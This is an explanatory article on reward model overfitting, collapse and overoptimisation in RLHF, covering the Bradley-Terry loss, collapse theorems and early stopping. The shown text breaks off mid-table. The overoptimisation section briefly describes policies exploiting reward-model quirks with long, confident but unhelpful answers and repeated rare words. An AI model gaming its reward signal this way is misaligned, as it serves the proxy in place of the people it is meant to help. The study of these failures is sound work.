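# Remedies for reward model overfitting in RLHF: early stopping, regularisation and changes to the training objective

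## How reward models are trained and three ways they go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare several answers to the same prompt. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score an answer to any prompt, giving higher scores to answers people prefer. The language model, called the policy at this stage, then trains to produce answers that score higher. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) is the landmark example, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, treats its recipe as the standard one for aligning language models with human preferences.

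RLHF uses a reward model because human rankings are slow and expensive to collect. InstructGPT's policy wrote about 256,000 answers in its last stage of training, far more than a team of 40 contractors could feasibly rank during training. The policy therefore learns from a network's approximation of human judgement, trained on a limited number of comparisons. Longer training can make that approximation worse or make the policy exploit it more, and a remedy for one of these problems may not fix the other.

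### One prompt through the pipeline

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they built InstructGPT. They started from GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next word of internet text, and fine-tuned it on about 13,000 prompts with example answers. This gave them a starting policy that already followed instructions reasonably well.

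Ouyang and colleagues' sample prompts include one for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. Suppose the starting policy writes four such stories, A to D, and a labeller ranks them from best to worst as B, D, A, C. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so this one contains six: B over D, B over A, B over C, D over A, D over C and A over C. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers four to nine responses at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and used about 33,000 prompts for this stage.

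Engineers train the reward model on these pairs. They usually start with a copy of the fine-tuned language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The model reads the prompt and one story together, and the number it outputs is that story's score. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, partly because larger reward models trained less stably.

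No labeller takes part in the final stage. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The policy's objective also contains a penalty for straying from where it began:

average score − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved. For each response, one divides its new probability by its old one and takes the logarithm, then averages the results over the trained policy's responses. The divergence is zero if no probabilities have changed. A response that has become ten times as likely contributes log 10, or about 2.3. The coefficient β sets how heavily training penalises the divergence; Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02.

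Liu and colleagues give the exact solution to this problem, which shows why the size of a score gap affects the policy as well as its direction. The solution multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. If two stories began equally likely, the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one become exp(gap/β) to one. These odds are about 2.7 to 1 when the gap equals β and about 20 to 1 when it is three times β. Real training runs stop short of the exact solution, but a wider gap still pushes the policy harder towards the preferred response.

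### The Bradley-Terry loss

To turn pairs into scores, the reward model needs a rule connecting the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers response w to response l at σ(r_w − r_l), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what the labeller actually chose:

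loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Training lowers the average of this quantity over all pairs. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

In one comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback that Liu and colleagues use as their running example, someone asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, noting that the information might be out of date, and the person preferred this answer. If a reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 3.0 and the Zuma answer 2.0, the difference is 1, the predicted probability of the person's choice is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Scores of 103 and 102 would give the same loss, because the loss depends only on the difference. This allowed Ouyang and colleagues to shift all their reward model's scores so that the labellers' own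 demonstrations had an average score of zero.

Other gaps give these values:

| Gap (preferred minus other) | Predicted probability of the human choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

In the last three rows, the reward model already ranks the two answers correctly, but the loss still falls as the gap between their scores widens. The slope of the loss shrinks from 0.27 at a gap of 1 to 0.02 at a gap of 4, but it never reaches zero. If nothing limits the scores, training on a correctly ranked pair keeps pushing its two scores apart for as long as training lasts.

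This is harmless for the question about the South African president, because hardly any informed reader would pick the other answer. It is a problem for the bear stories, because people disagree about which story is better.

### Loss, accuracy and calibration

Training runs in epochs, each a full pass through the training data. To check progress, researchers keep some comparisons out of training and compute the loss on those, called the held-out loss. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response has the higher score. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often things happen. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right.

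A reward model's held-out loss can get much worse without any change in how it ranks responses. Suppose three in four readers prefer story B to story A. A calibrated reward model scores B higher by log 3, about 1.1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75, and its average loss over many new readers is 0.56. If training then widens the gap to 4, accuracy stays at 75%, because the model still ranks B higher. But the average loss nearly doubles to 1.02, because the loss for each reader who prefers A is now 4.02. A model that gives both stories the same score has a lower average loss, 0.69.

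Guo and colleagues saw a similar effect in image classifiers, which train on a loss from the same family. They point out that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one of their runs, the test loss rose over a long stretch of training while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. Ouyang and colleagues report a related effect in the fine-tuning that produced their starting policy. Its validation loss rose after one epoch, but people preferred the answers it gave after more training. How serious a rising held-out loss is therefore depends on what the model will be used for.

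Accuracy also has limits as a measure of a reward model. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models trained on some of the labellers predicted those labellers' preferences with 72.4% accuracy and other labellers' preferences with 69.6%. When people disagree this much, no scoring rule gets close to 100% on new comparisons, and a model that does so on its training data must have fitted some labels that depended on who happened to judge the comparison. Researchers say that such a model interpolates, meaning that it fits every training comparison, including the noise.

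High accuracy does not guarantee a useful training signal either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the policy improves slowly if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy tends to write, however accurately it ranks them. A less accurate reward model can therefore be a better teacher, and the reward model that works best for training one language model may work poorly for another.

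In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) examined how far accuracy and calibration diverge in reward models from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark on which a reward model must pick the best of four responses. To measure calibration, they sorted predictions into bins by confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and success rate across the bins. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the relationship was imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact, checkable constraints. They suggest this may be because one small error in such tasks ruins the whole answer, so confidence tracks correctness less well than in tasks where quality comes in degrees.

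A raw score is even further from being a probability than a score gap is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single reward score needs a separate calibration step before it can be used as a confidence level. Multiplying every score by four leaves the rankings and accuracy unchanged, but it raises a predicted preference probability of 75% to almost 99%. It has the same effect on the policy as dividing β by four.

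None of these measures establishes whether the policy has improved, which in principle only people can judge. Because human judgements are expensive, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a fixed reward model in their place. This "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the small models, and used the gold model to measure each policy's true quality at almost no cost. This quality is "true" only by the experiment's own definition, because the gold model is also a learned approximation, with flaws that real labellers may not share.

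### Overfitting, collapse and overoptimisation

Reward overfitting happens while the reward model is being trained, before it is used to train a policy. The loss on held-out data rises while the training loss keeps falling, as Ouyang and colleagues saw when they trained for more than one epoch. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, illustrate the problem with a single prompt and three possible responses, whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains a thousand comparisons of the first response with the second, but only one of the first with the third. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third response wins that one comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, that single label makes a fully trained reward model score the third response infinitely far above the first, and the model's loss on fresh comparisons grows without limit.

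Reward collapse also happens while the reward model trains. Detecting it requires comparing the spread of scores within each prompt across different prompts, rather than looking at held-out loss. Song, Cai and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*. They argue that a request for a story should produce a smooth range of scores, while a question about a capital city should produce high scores for right answers and low scores for wrong ones. In their set-up, where scores lie between 0 and 1, a reward model that fits its rankings closely gives both prompts nearly the same set of scores, a result they also derive mathematically. The policy then has as much incentive to prefer the best story over the second best as to prefer a correct capital over the next-ranked answer.

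The example from Zhu and colleagues has overfitting without collapse, since it has only one prompt and collapse is a similarity between the scores for different prompts. Collapse without overfitting is also possible. Song and colleagues trained a reward model on noise-free labels that depended on response length, and the identical spread of scores appeared on test prompts as well as training prompts. They did not report the held-out loss. But if the labels have no noise and the model ranks new responses correctly, wider gaps between scores lower the loss on new pairs as well as on training pairs, so the held-out loss would not reveal the collapse.

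Overoptimisation appears one stage later, in the policy. The learned reward keeps rising while true quality, as measured by human judgement or a gold reward model, levels off and then falls. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the survey of the same title), Lambert explains that an overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimised policy gets better at the wrong task. His examples include long, confident answers that score well without being helpful, and policies that repeat rare words because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores.

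Zhu and colleagues see a closer connection and trace both faults to responses that appear in too few comparisons. Their three-response example supports this, because after the stray label a policy that follows the reward model settles on the third response, whose true score is 0. Their experiment with neural networks fits a single cause less well. They trained reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters on labels from a 6-billion-parameter gold model and kept each one at its lowest evaluation loss, so by the usual test none had overfitted. Policies trained against the models with the standard loss still lost true quality within a few thousand steps. Avoiding overfitting, as usually measured, therefore does not always prevent overoptimisation. The likely reason is that held-out comparisons resemble the training comparisons, which in InstructGPT's case came mostly from the starting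 policy, while optimisation moves the policy towards kinds of responses that nobody compared.

The terminology is not settled. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) uses "reward collapse" to mean that a reasoning model's chains of thought shrink below a set length while its accuracy drops. This meaning is unrelated to the spread of scores. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), "preference collapse" means that a policy almost entirely ignores minority preferences.

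The proposed remedies fall into three families. Early stopping ends training of the reward model or the policy before it has fully optimised its objective. Regularisation keeps the objective broadly the same but adds a penalty or softens the labels, so that extreme scores no longer improve it. Structural changes replace the utility function, so that even a fully trained reward model ends up with different scores. The utility function is an increasing function of each score gap, and the reward model is trained to maximise its sum over all the gaps. In the Bradley-Terry case it is log σ.

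## Why a fully fitted reward model scores every prompt alike

Suppose a labeller ranks four answers to the question about the South African president and four versions of the bear story. Two of the answers name Ramaphosa and two are wrong, so sensible scores might be 0.95, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05. The stories differ by degrees, so 0.9, 0.65, 0.4 and 0.15 might suit them better. But each ranking records only the order of the four responses, not how far apart they are in quality or what kind of prompt they answer.

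Song and colleagues worked out what happens when a reward model fits such rankings completely. They presented the result at a workshop of ICML 2023, a machine learning conference. Take a prompt x with n ranked responses, and write r_1 for the score of the best response, r_2 for the next, and so on down to r_n. Training maximises the following sum, added up over all prompts:

Σ U(r_i − r_j), over all pairs with i ranked above j

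Here U is the utility function, log σ in the Bradley-Terry case, and every score lies between 0 and 1.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 requires U to be increasing and strongly concave. A concave function has a slope that falls as its input grows, so each further widening of a gap adds less than the one before. Strong concavity means that the slope falls at no less than some fixed rate. If the network is also flexible enough to maximise the whole objective, its scores take the form

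r_i(x) = s_i + c(x)

The list s_1, ..., s_n depends on U and the number of responses, but not on the prompt. The constant c(x) may differ between prompts, but it shifts the scores of all responses to the same prompt by the same amount.

The constant appears because the objective, like the Bradley-Terry loss, depends only on differences between scores. Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 fixes the constant. Since U is increasing, the best response must score exactly 1 and the worst exactly 0; otherwise the model could raise the sum by spreading the scores further apart. Two prompts with the same number of ranked responses therefore end up with the same set of scores.

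A sufficiently flexible network can set the scores for each prompt independently, so it maximises the total by maximising each prompt's sum separately. When the responses are in rank order, that sum is the same function of their n scores for every prompt, so the prompt determines only which response gets which score.

It remains to show that this function has only one maximiser, up to an added constant. Suppose two lists of scores both reach the maximum, and average them. Each pair's gap in the averaged list is midway between its gaps in the two lists. By concavity, the pair's utility is at least the average of its utilities in the two lists, and strictly greater if the gaps differ. If any gap differed, the averaged list would therefore exceed the maximum, which is impossible. The two lists must have identical gaps, so they differ at most by a constant.

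A linear utility, U(z) = z, shows why the theorem needs concavity. With three responses, the sum is 2r_1 − 2r_3, because the middle score cancels. The middle response could score 0.9 for one prompt and 0.2 for another without changing the objective.

Strong concavity also limits the error in a model that is close to the maximum but hasn't reached it, which is the practical case. If the slope of U falls at a rate of at least m, and a prompt's sum is ε below its maximum, then the squared differences between its gaps and the ideal ones add up to at most 2ε/m. For log σ on gaps between 0 and 1, m is about 0.197. If a prompt has four responses and its sum is within 0.01 of the maximum, its gaps therefore have a root-mean-square error of at most about 0.13. Scores for different prompts will look much alike even when the model is only nearly fitted.

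### Four responses worked through

The choice of utility function affects the scores only when there are at least four responses. With four, the best response scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Reversing the ranking and replacing each score r with 1 − r leaves every gap unchanged, so the unique solution must be symmetrical, with scores (1, 1−a, a, 0) for some a between 0 and 0.5.

Raising a widens two gaps, the one between the first and second responses and the one between the third and fourth. It narrows three others: first to third, second to fourth, and second to third, the last of which shrinks twice as fast. The sum of utilities is

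2U(a) + 2U(1−a) + U(1−2a) + U(1)

and it peaks where the gain from widening equals the cost of narrowing:

U′(a) = U′(1−a) + U′(1−2a)

where U′ is the slope of U. For U(z) = log z, the slope is 1/z and the condition reduces to 5a² − 5a + 1 = 0, so a is about 0.276. Other utilities give these solutions:

| Utility function U(z) | a | Scores for every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| z | 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| log σ(z) | 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
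| log z | 0.276 | 1, 0.72, 0.28, 0 |
| log σ(4z) | about 0.30 | 1, 0.70, 0.30, 0 |
| −1/z | 0.319 | 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0 |

Each row applies to both the stories and the question about the president. The scores (1, 1, 0, 0) would suit two right answers and two wrong ones, while the scores from −1/z would suit four stories of gradually declining quality. Whichever utility an engineer picks, it will fit one kind of prompt and misrepresent the responses to the other.

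With the standard loss, the slope of log σ at a = 0 is 0.50 on the left of the condition, while the two slopes on the right add up to 0.54. Separating the top two stories even slightly would therefore increase the loss. A reward model with scores between 0 and 1 reaches its lowest Bradley-Terry loss by giving the top two stories the same score, although the labeller ranked one above the other. It does the same with the bottom two.

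Multiplying the gap by a constant before applying log σ changes this. With four responses, the top two scores separate once the multiplier exceeds log 3, or about 1.1, so the unscaled loss, whose multiplier is 1, leaves them equal. A multiplier of 4 has the same effect as keeping the ordinary loss and letting scores range from 0 to 4. The width of the permitted range therefore affects the relative spacing of scores in the Bradley-Terry case. It has no such effect for log z or −1/z, because stretching all the gaps by the same factor only adds a constant to the sum or multiplies the sum by a constant, respectively.

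### Many responses

As the number of responses per prompt grows, their scores approach a smooth distribution. Song and colleagues found that for two families of utility function, this limit is a Beta distribution, a standard family on the range from 0 to 1. Beta(p, p) has a density proportional to x^(p−1)(1−x)^(p−1), which is flat when p is 1 and concentrates near 0 and 1 as p falls towards 0.

Theorem 2 covers U(z) = z^γ with γ between 0 and 1. The distribution of scores approaches a Beta((1−γ)/2, (1−γ)/2) distribution, which places more of the scores near 0 and 1 as γ rises. For the square root, where γ = 0.5, about 31% of responses score below 0.1 and another 31% above 0.9.

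Theorem 3 covers U(z) = −z^(−γ) for 0 < γ ≤ 1. The paper's list of utilities omits the minus sign, but the function needs it to rise as the gap widens. The limiting distribution of scores is Beta((1+γ)/2, (1+γ)/2), so −1/z, where γ = 1, spreads the scores evenly from 0 to 1. The logarithm lies on the border between the two families and gives Beta(1/2, 1/2), which puts about 20% of responses in the lowest tenth of the range and 20% in the highest.

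These utilities never produce ties, because their slopes become infinite as the gap shrinks to zero. The slope of log σ at zero is finite, and Theorem 4 shows that in this case some share of the responses scores exactly 0 and an equal share scores exactly 1. For log σ(z), each share is at least 35%, so at least 70% of all responses receive one of two scores. For log σ(4z), each share is at least 3.5%.

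Comparing slopes gives the same bounds. Consider a response ranked near the top, with a share q of all responses above it. Raising its score widens its gap to each response below it, which increases the objective at a rate of at least U′(1). It also narrows its gap to each response above it, which reduces the objective at a rate of at most U′(0). As long as q is smaller than U′(1)/(U′(0) + U′(1)), the gains exceed the losses and the score rises until it reaches 1. This bound on q is 0.27/0.77 for log σ(z) and 0.018/0.518 for log σ(4z).

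The second bound greatly understates the effect. Approximate solutions of the limiting equations put a share of about 0.38 at each end for log σ(z) and about 0.20 for log σ(4z). The four-response table is a poor guide to longer rankings. With four responses, log σ(4z) spaces the scores almost as evenly as −1/z does, but with very many responses it puts about two-fifths of the scores at the extremes, while −1/z spreads them uniformly.

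### A language model fitted to 128 prompts

The theorem assumes a network that can reach the maximum. To check whether a real language model gets close, Song and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-1.3B for 10 epochs on 128 StackExchange prompts, each with five ranked responses. By the end, the model's scores had nearly the same distribution across prompts.

Five responses to a prompt produce ten pairs, so the whole dataset held 1,280 comparisons, about one for every million parameters. A network of this size can easily memorise that many labels over ten passes. The experiment therefore supports the claim that collapse can happen in a language model, not only in an idealised network. It is weaker evidence about ordinary practice, because InstructGPT's reward model trained on roughly 250 times as many prompts for a single epoch.

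The experiment also does not show how soon collapse begins. The theorem describes only the end of training, so a model might approach the shared distribution within one epoch or only after many. The same researchers' experiment with length-based labels is relevant to whether stopping early avoids the problem.

### How the number and choice of comparisons matter

When a prompt has only two responses, there is only one pair, and every increasing utility function gives the scores (1, 0), so collapse is complete. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training format as a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response. Unless several such pairs share a prompt, changing the utility function within Song and colleagues' framework cannot alter the fully fitted scores.

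With three responses, the top and bottom scores are fixed at 1 and 0, so only the middle score, r, has to be determined. The sum U(1−r) + U(r) + U(1) is largest at r = 0.5 for every strictly concave U, so all the concave utilities in the table above would give (1, 0.5, 0). They begin to differ at four responses, the fewest that InstructGPT's labellers ranked.

The shared list of rewards also depends on the number of responses. Under the unscaled log σ, five ranked responses receive (1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0), and nine receive a different list. If a dataset mixes rankings of different lengths, rewards will still vary somewhat between prompts even after complete collapse. This variation reflects how many responses the labeller saw for each prompt, not how open-ended the prompt is.

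The argument also assumes that every response has been compared with every other. If the data contain only neighbouring pairs, such as first against second and second against third, every strictly concave utility spaces the scores equally, so four responses receive (1, 0.67, 0.33, 0). Ties have a more useful effect. Suppose the labeller marks the two Ramaphosa answers as equally good and the two wrong answers as equally bad, and the engineers leave out the tied pairs. The four remaining pairs each compare a right answer with a wrong one, and any increasing utility gives (1, 1, 0, 0). The fully ranked stories would still receive (1, 0.72, 0.28, 0) under log z. The same utility function would then score the two prompts differently because their labels differ.

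### Scores without limits

Most reward models can output any number, so the theorem for bounded rewards does not describe them exactly. Without bounds, no set of scores is optimal for a full ranking under any strictly increasing utility, because doubling every gap between scores always raises the total utility.

The Bradley-Terry model has a finite solution if and only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in the first group has beaten some item in the second. Statisticians have known this condition since the 1950s, and Bong and Rinaldo (2021) restate it in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*. A single complete ranking always violates it because the top response has never lost, so the fitted gap between that response and the rest grows without limit.

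The result then depends on the path that training takes. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied linear models trained with the logistic loss, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss. They proved that when the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the parameters classifies every example correctly, the size of the parameters grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. The direction of the parameters approaches the max-margin solution, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given parameter size.

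If each response's score is treated as a separate parameter, the margins in their theorem are the gaps between scores, and the smallest gaps are between neighbours in the ranking. The max-margin solution makes these neighbouring gaps equal. The scores for every prompt with four responses therefore approach the same pattern, proportional to (1, 0.67, 0.33, 0), while each neighbouring gap grows by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in training steps. Collapse still occurs in this setting without the bounds, because the relative spacing becomes the same for every prompt even though the scores never converge.

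The effect is likely to be weaker in practice, for two reasons. First, training approaches the max-margin direction very slowly, with an error that shrinks only as one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so it will normally end long before the pattern is complete. Second, a real network computes all its scores from shared parameters, so the max-margin solution depends on the features of every prompt in the dataset and may leave wider gaps for some prompts than for others. The second reason does not apply in the bounded case, where a flexible enough network can still reach the same maximum for every prompt. Soudry and colleagues also caution that their result is specific to gradient descent, and that adaptive methods such as Adam, which is widely used for language models, change the direction of growth.

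Measurements on larger models do show gaps growing. Hong, Lee and colleagues trained reward models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 families on 51,200 comparisons. A reward model computes its score by multiplying a hidden state, the list of numbers produced by its last internal layer, by a set of final weights. The overall size of those weights started near 1 and hardly changed, but the distance between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses rose steadily over a single epoch in both of the 3-billion-parameter models the team tracked.

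This fits the prediction that the Bradley-Terry loss keeps pushing responses apart, and shows it happening within one pass through the data. But the distances also became more varied, with a long tail of very large ones. If they had become identical, comparable pairs would have varied less. The researchers did not compare the spread of scores across prompts, so their measurements support unbounded growth but do not test collapse.

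### Disagreement between labellers

A contradictory judgement can make the Bradley-Terry solution finite again. Suppose each pair among four responses has been compared once, with every result matching the same ranking, and then one more labeller prefers the worst response to the best. No group of responses is now undefeated by the rest, so the best-fitting scores span a range of about 1.6 instead of growing without limit. If the extra labeller had instead preferred the third response to the second, the solution would not be finite, because the first response would still be undefeated.

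With many judgements, disagreement keeps the scores finite and also determines the gap between them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) sets out the standard result that if a share p of people prefer one response to another, the logistic loss is lowest when the score gap is log(p/(1−p)). A pair of stories that splits readers 55 to 45 should therefore have a gap of 0.20, while a right and a wrong answer that split them 95 to 5 should have a gap of 2.94. The two kinds of prompt receive different scores under the same utility function because people's disagreement provides information that a single ranking leaves out.

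*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, then with enough comparisons the fitted scores converge to the true rewards, apart from an additive constant. This is consistent with the collapse theorem because the two results concern opposite conditions. Convergence requires so many comparisons that the model must average over conflicting labels, whereas collapse occurs when the model can fit the ranking for each prompt separately. In that case, if only one person was asked about a prompt, a preference held by 55% of people looks the same as a unanimous one.

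Ordinary preference data lie between these extremes. Engineers seldom collect many judgements of the same pair, but a network that has not memorised its data can still combine what it learns from similar prompts. If readers disagree about stories in general, the labels for different stories will conflict, and a model that fits their common pattern will keep its reward gaps small. Further training can remove this protection against collapse by letting the model memorise the noisy labels individually.

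### Later work on the result

Direct tests of the theorem since 2023 are hard to find, and no independent group appears to have repeated the GPT-Neo experiment. Hong, Li and colleagues (2024) give the best-developed response in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. They object to the proposed remedy of choosing U by prompt, but do not dispute that the problem exists.

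They attribute the problem to the Bradley-Terry model, which relates score gaps to preference strength by the same fixed rule for every pair and so leaves too little room for pairs that differ in how clear-cut they are. For a single pair where a known share p of people prefer one response, they show that their alternative loss produces a score gap proportional to log(p/(1−p)), with a larger multiplier for clear preferences than for ambiguous ones. They acknowledge that p is not available in practice. It cannot be determined from a single label for each pair.

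The theorem is difficult to dispute because it follows in a few lines from its assumptions, but it is unclear how closely working reward models match those assumptions. One could test this directly by training a large model on noisy human rankings of four or more responses, stopping training at the usual point, and comparing the spread of scores for factual questions with the spread for open-ended requests.

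## Stopping reward model training early

A reward model averages over people's disagreements until it memorises its labels, which can happen with longer training. The simplest remedy is to stop training before then. Engineers either train for a fixed number of epochs or save checkpoints (copies of the model) during training and keep the one that does best on held-out comparisons.

### The one-epoch rule

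Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model for one epoch because further epochs quickly made its validation loss worse. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered much less, and changing it by as much as 50% gave similar results.

The reward model initially overfitted after a single epoch. A labeller who ranks nine responses to a prompt produces 36 comparisons, and each response appears in eight of them. Because the team shuffled the comparisons from all prompts into one dataset, the same response could contribute to eight separate updates in one pass.

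They fixed this by putting all the comparisons from one prompt in the same update. The model then scored each story once per epoch, and all 36 comparisons used those nine scores. This took much less computation and greatly improved accuracy and loss on the validation data.

One epoch can therefore involve quite different amounts of repetition. It uses each response once if every prompt has a single pair of responses, but eight times if the data are all the pairs from rankings of nine responses, shuffled together.

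### Why the first updates are the most reliable

The three-response example from Zhu and colleagues shows why stopping early helps. It is a three-armed bandit, a standard toy problem in which each option, or arm, has a payoff to be learned. The reward model is a table with one score per arm. Only arm 1 has a payoff above zero, and arm 3 appears in only one of the 1,001 comparisons.

If arm 3 wins that comparison, which happens 27% of the time, full training pushes its score infinitely far above arm 1's, and a policy trained on the reward model will wrongly pick arm 3. If arm 1 wins, full training pushes its score infinitely far above arm 3's, and the policy will correctly pick arm 1. The reward model is still overfitted in this case, because it predicts that arm 3 will never win, when arm 3 should win 27% of future comparisons.

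In the general version of the example, how often each pair appears is also random. Each of n comparisons has a probability of 1/n of being between arms 1 and 3. When n is above 500, arm 3 appears exactly once with probability at least 0.36, and it then wins with probability at least 0.26. Multiplying these gives at least a 9% chance that the fully trained model prefers a worthless arm and has an arbitrarily large loss on new comparisons. Zhu and colleagues note that with more arms, the chance of an arbitrarily large loss can come close to 1.

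Now suppose training stops after one step. All the scores start out equal, so the model predicts a probability of 0.5 for every comparison, and every label pushes equally hard. Each win raises an arm's score by a fixed amount and each loss lowers it by the same amount. This gives Theorem 3.1, in which α is the step size with constant factors absorbed:

score(a) − score(b) = α × [net wins of a − net wins of b]

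An arm's net wins are its wins minus its losses. Suppose arm 1 beats arm 2 in 731 of their thousand comparisons, the expected number, and loses its one comparison with arm 3:

| Arm | True score | Wins | Losses | Net wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 731 | 270 | 461 |
| 2 | 0 | 269 | 731 | −462 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After one training step, arm 1 ranks clearly highest. The stray label barely moves arm 3 from its starting point, because a single comparison can shift it by only one unit.

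This protection lasts for many training steps. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a loss averaged over all 1,001 comparisons, the gap between arms 1 and 2 takes about 550 steps to reach 0.9, close to its true value of 1. Arm 3 takes about 60,000 steps to overtake arm 1. Stopping between those points gives nearly the right gap for the well-tested pair and the right choice of best arm.

The theorem is only a rough guide to real training. InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, in batches of 64, make about 520 updates per epoch. Together they approximate one large step only while the gaps between scores remain small, but a useful reward model has sizeable gaps. A neural network also doesn't learn each response's score separately. Its closest equivalent to a frequently compared arm is a feature that the preferred response has in many comparisons, such as a correct answer or a clear explanation.

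Even so, Zhu and colleagues found that their neural reward models, trained with the standard loss, began to overfit after one to two epochs, about when the one-epoch rule would stop training.

### What an undertrained model gets wrong

Arms 2 and 3 have the same true score, but after one step arm 3's estimated score is halfway between those of arms 1 and 2. Rescaling cannot correct this, because multiplying all the scores until arms 1 and 2 are the right distance apart leaves a gap of 0.5 between arms 1 and 3 instead of 1. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a one-step estimate may be far from the truth, which is part of their case for iterative data smoothing, a method that softens the labels as training proceeds.

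Ranking by net wins also favours responses that appear in many comparisons. Suppose one response beats a rival in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, while another beats the same rival in 9 of 10. Their net wins are 200 and 8, so one training step scores the first response far higher, although the second has the better record. Giving rarely compared responses low scores helps when their good records are due to luck and hurts when they are better. This caution is usually worthwhile in RLHF, because RLHF trains the policy towards high scores and the policy will exploit a response that scores too high by accident, whereas a good response with too low a score is only a missed opportunity.

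In this simple setting, stopping early does not prevent reward collapse. If a labeller ranks four responses, their net wins (wins minus losses) are 3, 1, −1 and −3, whatever the prompt. After one training step, the four bear stories and the four answers about South Africa's president have the same evenly spaced scores. Changing the utility function would make no difference at this point, provided its slope at zero is finite, because every gap between scores is zero when the step begins. Stopping early can help a real network preserve information in the labels about people's disagreements, but it cannot supply that information if the labels lack it.

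Stopping early also does little about mistakes that many labels share. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how strongly reward models favour long answers. In WebGPT, one of the datasets they used, people compared answers to open-ended questions and preferred the longer one only 55.7% of the time. But when the researchers' reward model scored eight answers to the same question, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72.

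That model had not trained for long, because the researchers stopped training each reward model when its held-out accuracy stopped rising, usually within one or two epochs. Many comparisons each weakly favour longer responses, so a model can learn a preference for length early. Zhu and colleagues caution that their account is about random variation in people's preferences, and that bias may also contribute to overfitting and overoptimisation.

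### Is one epoch the right amount?

Singhal and colleagues also trained reward models for five epochs to study how the models' predictions changed. They report that held-out accuracy had not fallen significantly by the end. For most training pairs, the average score gap over epochs two to five was close to zero, which suggests that the models had not memorised those labels. This is only limited evidence against a strict one-epoch rule, because accuracy can hold steady while a model becomes overconfident, and the researchers did not train policies against the five-epoch models.

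Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested the rule more directly in *RewardBench 2*. They trained reward models for one, two and three epochs and tested each one on their benchmark, where guessing would score about 25 on most questions. Most runs started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on example answers, and one started from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The Tulu preference data contain 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o, and the Skywork data contain 80,000 drawn from existing datasets.

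| Starting model and data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu model, Tulu data | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu model, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu model, Tulu data | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu model, Skywork data | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen model, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

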